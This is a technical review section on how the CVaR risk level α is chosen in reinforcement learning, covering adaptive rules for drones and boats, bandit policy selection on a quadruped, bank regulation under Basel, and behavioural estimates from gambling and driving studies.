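*Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (Liu, van Kampen and de Croon, 2022) adjusts α during the flight of a 27.5-gram drone that detects obstacles with four lasers. The aim is to fly fast in open space and carefully in clutter. The method measures the spread of the lower half of the critic's predicted returns as V, the average squared distance of those quantiles from the median. It lowers α when V rises from one step to the next and raises α when V falls.

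Because the rule adds up successive changes in V, the intermediate values cancel. With the settings in the paper, the level is a fixed function of how far V has moved from its starting value V₀:

α = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + c · exp(V − V₀))

The constant c determines the starting level. If α starts at 0.9, an increase of 2 in V lowers it to 0.57, and an increase of 4 lowers it to 0.22. V is measured in squared units of reward, so the level depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward would not change which policy is best at a fixed α, but it would quadruple the change in V, so the increase of 2 would become 8 and α would fall to 0.10 instead of 0.57.

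The table gives the results in 100 simulated rooms with 12 obstacles each. Episodes that neither reached the goal nor ended in a collision ran out of time.

| Level | Reached the goal | Collided | Average flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 18.5 s |
| 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 13.2 s |
| 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 9.5 s |
| 0.75 | 62% | 31% | 8.6 s |
| 1 | 57% | 41% | 8.1 s |
| Automatic | 70% | 15% | 11.8 s |

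The automatic rule has the best success and collision rates, but its 3-point lead in success rate over α = 0.25 could easily be due to chance with 100 rooms.

In real rooms, each agent made 15 flights. The automatic agent and the one fixed at 0.1 never collided, while the risk-neutral agent collided five times. The automatic agent was 15% to 20% faster than the one fixed at 0.1. Liu and colleagues did not fly the drone at any fixed level between 0.1 and 1, so a fixed level of 0.5 might have done just as well. When they placed a U-shaped obstacle in the way, every agent got stuck in the obstacle's corner.

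*Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, McConnell and Englot, 2023) uses a simpler signal, the distance to the nearest obstacle, to choose α for a simulated boat in unknown currents. It sets α to that distance divided by the sensor's 10-metre range, or to 1 if no obstacle is in range. At 2 metres, α is 0.2. This rule does not depend on the scale of the rewards, but it does not adjust α for a dangerous current in open water.

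### Disagreement between networks

In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Online Risk-awareness Adaption*, Wu and Huang (2023) train several networks that each estimate the mean return of every action. Differences between their estimates indicate the agent's lack of knowledge rather than randomness in the environment. The agent values an action at the α-quantile of these estimates, with α between 0.1 and 1.

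To choose α, the method finds the quantile that has changed least as the networks learned. Suppose five networks estimate an action's return at 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10, and after an update at 5, 7, 8, 10 and 12. The lowest estimate moved by 3 and the highest by 2, but the middle one did not move, so the method sets α to about 0.5. It repeats this search over the whole history as training proceeds, with some random perturbation.

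The rule therefore chooses the level to keep estimates stable, and none of its quantities measures harm. The level also has a different meaning from α in CVaR. A level of 0.1 selects a low estimate of the mean, not the average of the worst 10% of episodes, and a level of 1 selects the most optimistic network, not the risk-neutral value. Wu and Huang's method also did well at packing a knapsack, a task without randomness, so the level there cannot express an attitude to unlucky outcomes.

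They also retrained the drone agents and tested each one in 500 runs per obstacle density. With 12 obstacles, their method reached the goal in 64% of runs, collided in 28% and ran out of time in 8%. The risk-neutral agent reached the goal in 52%, collided in 25% and ran out of time in 23%. The improvement came from fewer timeouts. With 2 and 6 obstacles, their method also reached the goal more often but had no fewer collisions.

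### Automatic rules against the best fixed level

The review *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) reports that the drone rule achieves higher success rates than fixed policies. Tests by other researchers support this less strongly. Wu and Huang included the rule in their comparison, and *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside the distance rule on indoor drones and simulated boats. The table shows success rates with standard training.

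| Test | Best fixed level tested | Its success rate | Spread rule | Distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 12 obstacles (Liu and colleagues) | 0.25 | 67% | 70% | not tested |
| Drone, 12 obstacles (Wu and Huang) | 1 | 52% | 54% | not tested |
| Indoor drone (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.5 | 70% | 69% | 63% |
| Boat, easiest setting (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 | 93% | 89% | 93% |
| Boat, hardest setting (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 | 73% | 65% | 74% |

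Neither rule clearly beats the best fixed level. The comparison somewhat favours the fixed levels, because a designer could not know before the test which of them would do best. The best level for the drone also differs between the three papers, so finding it takes some work.

The boat experiments show one way automatic rules can fail. The agents trained only as risk-neutral, and in the hardest setting they reached the goal in just 17% of runs at α = 0.25. Their critic was trained on one policy while the agent followed another, a mismatch that Tang and colleagues describe. A rule that lowers α near obstacles moves such an agent towards levels at which it performs badly.

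Zhang and colleagues replace α with a worst case over weightings of the predicted returns. Their agent considers every set of weights on 64 quantiles of the return within a distance ρ of equal weights, and values each action at the lowest weighted average. With their own training method, the agent reached the goal in 87% of runs in the hardest boat setting, compared with 83% for the best fixed levels. On the indoor drone, both approaches reached 84%.

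The designer must now choose ρ. Zhang and colleagues used separate validation scenarios to choose 0.005 for the boat and 0.0001 for the drone. Both values are so small that the selected agents are almost risk-neutral. If returns follow a normal distribution, ρ = 0.005 subtracts 0.1 standard deviations from the mean, about as much as CVaR at α = 0.95, and ρ = 0.0001 matches an α of about 0.995.

### When the level keeps moving

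An agent that changes α within an episode no longer maximises CVaR at any one level. Static CVaR also requires α to change during the episode, but in Chow and colleagues' analysis it rises after an unlucky step, whereas the distance rule lowers α when a gust pushes a drone towards an obstacle. This may be sensible, but a designer cannot describe the result as the best average over the worst 10% of flights.

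Changing the level also changes the objective the learner is optimizing. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) measures how much this hurts performance in a simpler setting than reinforcement learning. A learner makes T decisions in sequence, each with a random cost that is convex in the decision and a CVaR level that the learner does not choose. Regret compares the CVaR of the learner's costs with that of the best decision at each step.

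The total variation of α is the sum of the absolute changes from one decision to the next. Call it A, and let F be the corresponding total for changes in the cost function. With enough samples and access to gradients, Wang and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than

T^(2/3) · (A + F)^(1/3)

apart from constants and logarithms. If the learner sees only the costs, the bound becomes T^(4/5) · (A + F)^(1/5). The average regret per decision shrinks towards zero in both cases as long as A and F grow more slowly than T.

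Annealing the level from 1 to 0.05 without ever raising it gives a total variation of 0.95, however many decisions the annealing takes. A rule that alternates between 0.8 and 0.1 adds 0.7 at every decision, so A grows in proportion to T and the bound guarantees nothing. When Wang and colleagues switched between these two levels more often in a simulation of parking prices, regret rose.

Changes at small levels matter most. In the proof, moving from one level to another changes CVaR by at most the largest possible cost times the change in 1/α. Going from 1 to 0.95 changes 1/α by about 0.05, while going from 0.1 to 0.05 changes it by 10. The full bound simplifies the calculation by replacing the change in 1/α with A times 1/α², where α is the smallest level used. This makes the bound loose. When annealing from 1 to 0.05, 1/α² is 400 and the product is 380, although 1/α changes by only 19.

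These results assume convex costs, an assumption that does not hold when training a neural network. They also take the sequence of levels as given, so an agent can have low regret even when those levels allow far too much risk.

### Letting a bandit choose between policies

Zeng and Dixit keep α fixed within each policy and choose between policies from the rewards that a robot earns. They train quadruped policies at α = 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 under their CVaR constraint, plus a risk-neutral one. In operation, a bandit algorithm treats each policy as an option with an unknown mean return. It tries every option once, then repeatedly runs the one with the highest score:

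score = m + √(2vL/n) + 3RL/n

Here m and v are the mean and variance of the option's returns so far, n is the number of times the robot has tried it, and R is the range of possible returns. L grows logarithmically with the total number of episodes. The last two terms make the score an optimistic estimate of the mean, known as an upper confidence bound. They shrink as n grows, so the algorithm keeps trying an option only while it might still be the best.

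The simulations show why the confidence level is hard to choose in advance. Zeng and Dixit trained ten policies at each level and tested them in eight conditions that differed from those in training.

| Change from training | Levels with the best results |
|---|---|
| Drifting noise in the velocity readings | smallest levels |
| Commands to the joints delayed by 0.05 s | smallest levels |
| Rough ground, with height differences up to 10 cm | smallest levels |
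| A random push every 5 s | smallest levels |
| Random friction | 0.25 |
| Outdated sensor readings 60% of the time | 0.25 |
| Joint controllers much weaker or stronger | risk-neutral |
| A 20-degree slope | risk-neutral |

With noisy velocity readings or delayed commands, the policy trained at 0.05 had nearly twice both the mean return and the CVaR of the risk-neutral one. The mean can improve because the test conditions differ from training, and a small α guards against such differences. Zeng and Dixit describe the last two conditions as the closest to training, but the robot had trained on flat ground, so a designer might not have predicted the result on the slope.

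They then tested three of the policies on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. On the grass, soft 11 cm cones lay hidden under the turf, and the robot had to stay on its feet for 80 seconds. The last column gives the bandit's probability of choosing each policy after 5,000 control steps, or about two minutes, in separate trials, seven per surface.

| Surface | Policy | Success rate | Reward per second | Bandit's final choice |
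|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | α = 0.05 | 100% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Flat | α = 0.25 | 100% | 1.31 | 0 |
| Flat | risk-neutral | 100% | 1.35 | 1 |
| Ramp | α = 0.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 0 |
| Ramp | α = 0.25 | 70% | 1.32 | 1 |
| Ramp | risk-neutral | 30% | 1.18 | 0 |
| Grass | α = 0.05 | 85% | 1.01 | 0 |
| Grass | α = 0.25 | 60% | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| Grass | risk-neutral | 55% | 1.09 | 0.47 |

On flat ground and the ramp, the bandit settled within two minutes on the policy with the highest reward, which also had the highest success rate or tied for it. On grass, it ruled out α = 0.05, the policy that stayed upright most often.

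The success rates are approximate, because Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per policy on each surface and 70% of 15 is not a whole number. The risk-neutral policy also has the highest reward rate on grass in their text, but the policy with α = 0.25 has the highest in their table.

### Return as a guide to caution

The result on grass illustrates the main objection to this method. Choosing α by mean return tunes it for performance, like a learning rate, so it does not reflect how much harm anyone is willing to accept. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their bandit does not account for risk during execution and so does not favour safer policies with lower rewards.

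More data would not fix this. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, policy A from the section on rare disasters still has a higher mean than the safe policy B, so a bandit with perfect information about both would choose A. An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.05 would choose B. Selecting by the mean cancels the caution gained by training at a small α.

Episode length also matters. The bandit used episodes of 10 steps, or a fifth of a second at 50 commands per second. A policy can put the robot off balance in one episode and the fall can come in the next, when a different policy may be running. On grass, multiplying the reward per second by the average time upright gives roughly 78 per trial for α = 0.05, 67 for 0.25 and 70 for the risk-neutral policy. A bandit that scored whole 80-second trials might therefore have selected α = 0.05, which the 10-step bandit ruled out, but it would have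 needed far longer than two minutes.

Because the bandit learns from returns, the robot also has to experience the failures it should avoid. A quarter of the way through the ramp trials, the bandit still chose the risk-neutral policy with probability 0.54, although that policy failed in 70% of the separate ramp trials. The score also favours erratic policies while the algorithm is learning. With L = 10, if two policies have the same mean after 20 tries but variances of 1 and 16, the more variable one scores 3 points higher. Learning this way is acceptable for a small robot on turf with soft obstacles, but not for a vehicle among pedestrians.

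Zeng and Dixit reply, as before, that any level fixed in advance is likely to be miscalibrated. Their results support this, since no single level was best across the eight simulated conditions or the three real surfaces. At a level of 0.05, which a designer might choose for safety, the robot failed to climb the ramp in 30% of trials, while the risk-neutral policy led to frequent falls.

The reply holds when α is meant to protect against errors in the simulator and a failure does little harm beyond the lost reward. It does not help when α is meant to limit harm, because observing a policy in its environment can show how often it fails but not how many failures are acceptable. A designer can serve both purposes by first excluding every policy that fails too often in simulation, then letting the bandit choose among the rest.

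The bandit could also score policies by their CVaR or their rate of falls, although with CVaR someone would still have to choose the evaluation level. Zeng and Dixit leave the use of explicit risk measures during operation as an open problem.

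## How practitioners, regulators and behavioural studies arrive at a level

Sweeps, schedules and automatic rules still require someone to decide how much weight to give bad outcomes. Researchers often use the confidence level from earlier papers, and banks use the one their regulator sets. A few studies have tried to infer the level from how people behave.

### Levels in published experiments

In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) trained agents at α = 0.25 on three simulated tasks: deciding when to replace a machine, choosing drugs for HIV and dosing insulin for type 1 diabetes. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization for Long-Term Contract vs. Spot Allocation Decisions*, Papageorgiou (2025) judged plans for selling electricity by the worst 10% and 5% of profits. The table lists these levels along with some from papers described earlier.

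| Level α | Work | What the tail consists of | Reason given for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Keramati and colleagues | returns of whole episodes | none in the main text |
| 0.25 | Schubert and colleagues | the critic's estimates of future return, at each step | common in the field |
| 0.18 | *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, grid world | returns, from the start or from each state | the measures under comparison diverge there |
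| 0.1 | Chen and colleagues | returns of whole episodes | most recent work uses it |
| 0.1 and 0.05 | Papageorgiou | profits across price scenarios | none for these two values |
| 0.05 | McCarthy and colleagues | costs of whole episodes | read as a limit that holds in 95% of episodes |
| 0.05 | Yu and Shen | rewards of single steps | none where they set it |

Three of the seven rows have no reason for the chosen level, and two have only common practice as the reason. Only McCarthy and colleagues connect the level to how often a bad outcome may happen, and their CVaR constraint is stricter than a limit on that frequency.

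Common practice is weak support for choosing 0.25. Schubert and colleagues cite two papers for the claim that this level is common, but one is by Keramati and colleagues, who do not argue for the value. In the machine task, the exact level hardly matters. Running the machine to the end costs 8 on average, but the cost varies a lot, while replacing it at the last moment costs about 10 and varies little. Replacement is the best policy at 0.25 and would also be the best at 0.05 or 0.45.

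In the diabetes task, the level has little connection to the rate of medical harm. While Keramati and colleagues trained their agent, the three simulated patients had dangerously high or low blood glucose in 1.4% to 4.2% of episodes. Even if all those episodes fell in the worst quarter, they would make up only 6% to 17% of it, and the rest would be milder results. Keramati and colleagues say their method suits settings where some outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

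Smaller levels appear in tasks with a built-in hazard. Greenberg and colleagues used 0.05 in the Guarded Maze and 0.01 in the driving and server tasks. Each level is below the probability of the task's hazard, so the tail can consist entirely of episodes in which the hazard occurs. This tests caution clearly, but designers working outside a simulator rarely know the hazard's probability so well.

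The need for many samples may lead researchers to choose less extreme levels. Jeong and Hong ran many of their tests at 0.2, as did Luo and Delage, whose batches had only 20 episodes.

### Energy and other fields outside finance

Liu and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no procedure for choosing α appears to be universally accepted, citing a survey by Filippi, Guastaroba and Speranza, *Conditional value-at-risk beyond finance* (2020). They attribute the difficulty to CVaR itself, so a better training method would not remove it.

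According to Liu and colleagues, energy studies often evaluate standard levels between 0.1 and 0.01. For policies A and B from the section on rare disasters, moving from 0.1 to 0.01 would lower the highest tolerated probability of disaster from 1 in 5,050 to 1 in 50,500. Liu and colleagues trained their own language models at levels from 0.1 to 0.9, which overlap with the energy studies' range only at 0.1, so the standard values in one field are no guide to those in another.

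Papageorgiou, who works at ExxonMobil, describes how a company makes such a choice. A generator with 500 megawatts to sell must decide how much to commit to fixed-price contracts before it knows the spot prices at which it will sell the rest. The model maximises a weighted sum of mean profit and CVaR over 100 price scenarios, with a weight of 0.01 on the mean.

Papageorgiou finds no clear rule for setting either the weight or the confidence level α. The company's users understood mean profit well, so Papageorgiou fixed the weight and varied α. In Papageorgiou's experience, stakeholders do not know which α describes their attitude to risk, so asking them for one would not help.

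Stakeholders see a ratio of reward to risk. The numerator is the gain in mean profit over a plan that sells everything under contract. The denominator is the loss in average profit across the worst 10% of scenarios, compared with the same plan. Suppose contracts alone earn 100, and a plan with some spot sales earns 110 on average and 95 in its worst tenth. The ratio is then 10/5 = 2. Stakeholders can fix a share of spot sales and read off the ratio, or require a ratio such as 2 and read off the share. Papageorgiou reports that they preferred these curves to the usual plot of risk against return.

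The ratio still depends on the chosen level. If the same plan earned 92 in its worst 5% of scenarios, its ratio at that level would be 1.25, and someone who demanded 2 to 1 would reject it. Papageorgiou shows curves for both tails, so readers can see this dependence. The ratio also depends on the choice of scenarios. Papageorgiou grouped the historical prices into clusters and kept the sample nearest the centre of each, which tends to omit extreme cases. The worst 5% of the scenarios may therefore be milder than the worst 5% of the historical record.

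Papageorgiou defines the tail as the worst 1 − α of profits, which makes α = 0 the risk-neutral value, but later equates α = 1 with the risk-neutral model. Anyone who borrows levels from this work needs to check which convention applies.

### The level in bank regulation

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. Its rules on market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices, use expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, at a fixed confidence level.

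In a paper on the reform of these rules, the Basel Committee says the financial crisis showed that banks held too little capital against trading losses. The Committee also wanted rules that supervisors could apply consistently across countries. Its *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016) set out a new standard, which it revised in 2019. A version of the chapter on banks' own risk models, *Internal models approach*, took effect on 1 January 2023.

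The text published by the Bank for International Settlements requires banks to calculate expected shortfall every day, for the whole bank and for each trading desk that uses its own model, at a "97.5th percentile, one-tailed confidence level" (α = 0.025). The rule itself gives no reason for this level. Banks and their supervisors may apply stricter standards.

Arithmetic suggests one. The earlier rules used VaR at 99%. If losses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the two measures are:

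- VaR at 99%: 2.33σ
- expected shortfall at 97.5%: φ(1.96)/0.025 × σ = 2.34σ

Here φ is the standard normal density, and 1.96 is the distribution's 97.5th percentile. The results differ by about 0.5%, so for normal losses the new level gives roughly the same result as the old one. An exact match would need a tail of about 2.6%. In Mafusalov and Uryasev's terms, 2.6% is the buffered probability of a loss whose ordinary probability is 1%.

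The match weakens when extreme losses are more common. For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails than the normal, expected shortfall at 97.5% is about 11% higher than VaR at 99%. The gap is much larger for policy A, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning −1000. The return at the edge of the worst 1% is 10, because the −1000 return is rarer than that, but the average over the worst 2.5% is −30.4. The new measure is therefore close to the old one for ordinary losses, but it also reflects rare large losses that don't affect VaR.

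A reinforcement learning designer could copy this approach if a task already had an accepted limit. For example, operators may have long required costs to stay below some value in 95% of runs. If costs are normally distributed, a CVaR constraint with the same limit would be about equally strict at α = 0.125. Most tasks in the reinforcement learning literature have no such established limit, and their returns are often far from normal.

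Banking also uses the level for a different purpose. Expected shortfall helps to set a bank's capital requirement, and a regulator can correct a lax level by multiplying the result. For normally distributed losses, moving from 97.5% to 99% raises expected shortfall by 14%, the same effect as a 14% surcharge. An agent uses CVaR to choose between policies, and multiplying every policy's CVaR by 1.14 would not change its choice. Basel's 97.5% level is therefore poor evidence that 0.025 is right for a robot.

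### Estimates from a gambling task

Gagne and Dayan tried to estimate α from people's choices. They used data from an earlier study with more than 2,000 participants, keeping the 792 who responded on every trial. Each participant made two choices on each of 200 trials. The first choice, between two symbols, led to one of two further pairs of options, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The second choice gave a reward or nothing, and the probability of a reward drifted over time.

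The model in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* assumes that a participant keeps a mean and a variance for the value of each option, and that the variance grows while the option goes untried. Choices are partly random but favour the option with the higher CVaR. Gagne and Dayan fitted seven parameters to each person's choices, including the learning rate, the tendency to repeat a choice and the CVaR level α, which they restricted to values between 0.1 and 1.

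The study compared the CVaR model with one in which α was fixed at 1, using a score that penalises extra parameters. The CVaR model fitted better for 40.2% of participants, or about 318 people, many of whom had an estimated α below 0.2. For most participants, the data did not justify adding risk aversion to the model. The CVaR model's average score was only slightly better, at 368.8 against 371.5 (lower is better).

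A small α has only a slight effect on such choices. In one simulation, an option that had given high rewards stopped giving them. A simulated participant with α = 1 switched to the alternative on trial 10, and others with α = 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 switched on trials 11, 12 and 13. Slow learning or a habit of repeating choices would cause a similar delay, so Gagne and Dayan tested their method on choices simulated with known levels. The rank correlation between the true and estimated α was 0.71, which they call moderately good.

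A participant's estimated α also depends on an assumption about variance. Gagne and Dayan set the variance of a long-untried option to 0.1, so that its CVaR would be about 0 at the lowest permitted level. With a variance of 0.0625, the same reluctance to try such an option would correspond to an α of about 0.1 rather than 0.2. The order of participants from bold to cautious is probably more reliable than any single participant's level.

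The estimates mostly measure dislike of unfamiliar options, since the variance represents uncertainty about the reward probabilities. The task is also too short to distinguish between fixed, static and nested CVaR, which fitted the choices equally well. A designer therefore cannot infer from an estimate of 0.2 whether to apply that level once per episode or at every step.

### Estimates from simulated driving

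In 2017, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues had ten people follow an erratic car in a simulated driving game, as closely as they could without hitting it. Their paper, *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's objective from their actions. The method needed one minute of driving per person.

The study infers a set of probability distributions, called the risk envelope, rather than an α, and assumes that the driver prepares for the worst distribution in the set. CVaR is the special case in which every outcome's probability can be multiplied by at most 1/α. A more general envelope can describe a driver who exaggerates the chance of one event but not of others.

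Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, repeated the experiment with ten participants in a more realistic simulator, with a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car held its course, accelerated or braked (with a probability of 0.3 each) or changed lanes (with a probability of 0.1). Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. They practised for a minute, then drove for one minute to provide training data and another as a test.

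Some participants stayed close to the leading car, while one averaged about six car lengths behind it. For that driver, the risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leading car about 22% more accurately than a risk-neutral model. The inferred envelope put too much probability on braking and too little on acceleration.

Such a result would be hard to convert into a level even if CVaR described the driver exactly. The true probability of braking at each decision is 0.3, so any α of 0.3 or below allows the driver to treat braking as certain. A driver who always acts as if the other car is about to brake could therefore have a level of 0.3, 0.05 or 0.001. Even the driver's response to the lane change, the rarest event in the game, cannot distinguish between levels below 0.1.

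The method also infers how much the driver dislikes being too close, too far behind or out of lane. A large gap may result from a pessimistic view of the other car or from a strong dislike of being close. One minute of driving contains only 40 manoeuvres, about four of them lane changes, so there is little data to distinguish these explanations.

### From modest stakes to catastrophe

Liu and colleagues suggest that future work might calibrate α from behavioural or preference data. For catastrophic risks, this would mean extrapolating from people's choices about a few coins or a simulated collision to choices about events that could kill people.

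CVaR makes extrapolating from small stakes to large ones seem easy, because multiplying every outcome by the same positive number never changes which option has the better CVaR. Singh and colleagues consider the family of measures that includes CVaR an improvement on expected utility, in which a person values each outcome separately and then averages the values. They cite Rabin's calibration theorem (2000), which shows that under expected utility, slight risk aversion over moderate costs implies unrealistic risk aversion over large ones. CVaR avoids that problem by assuming that attitudes to risk are the same at every scale, but an experiment with small stakes cannot test that assumption.

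Even at small stakes, the fitted levels have implausible consequences. Consider a coin toss that either loses an amount L or wins an amount G. A person who maximises CVaR accepts it only if

G/L ≥ 0.5/(α − 0.5)

for α above 0.5. The win must be at least 1.1 times the loss at α = 0.95, twice the loss at 0.75 and five times the loss at 0.6. At 0.5 or below, the tail consists only of losses, so no win is large enough. Taken literally, a participant with an α of 0.2 would refuse to risk one cent for an even chance of a million dollars. Hardly anyone would refuse, so the estimate describes behaviour in that task and not a general attitude to risk.

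The experiments also contain no rare events. To tell α = 0.01 from α = 0.001, a study would need choices that involve outcomes with probabilities of that order, and neither 200 trials nor a minute of driving provides them. Researchers could describe such gambles in words, but the answers would be hypothetical. Gagne and Dayan describe the stakes in their task as extremely low and say they have not shown that the risk aversion they found extends to other choices.

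Behavioural estimates are better suited to predicting people and adapting to their preferences, which is what Singh and colleagues developed them for. An automated car could use them to anticipate how the driver behind will react, or to keep a distance that its owner finds comfortable. The stakes in these uses are close to those in the data. But the acceptable rate of fatal crashes caused by the car also concerns people outside it, and the owner's driving does not reveal their preferences.
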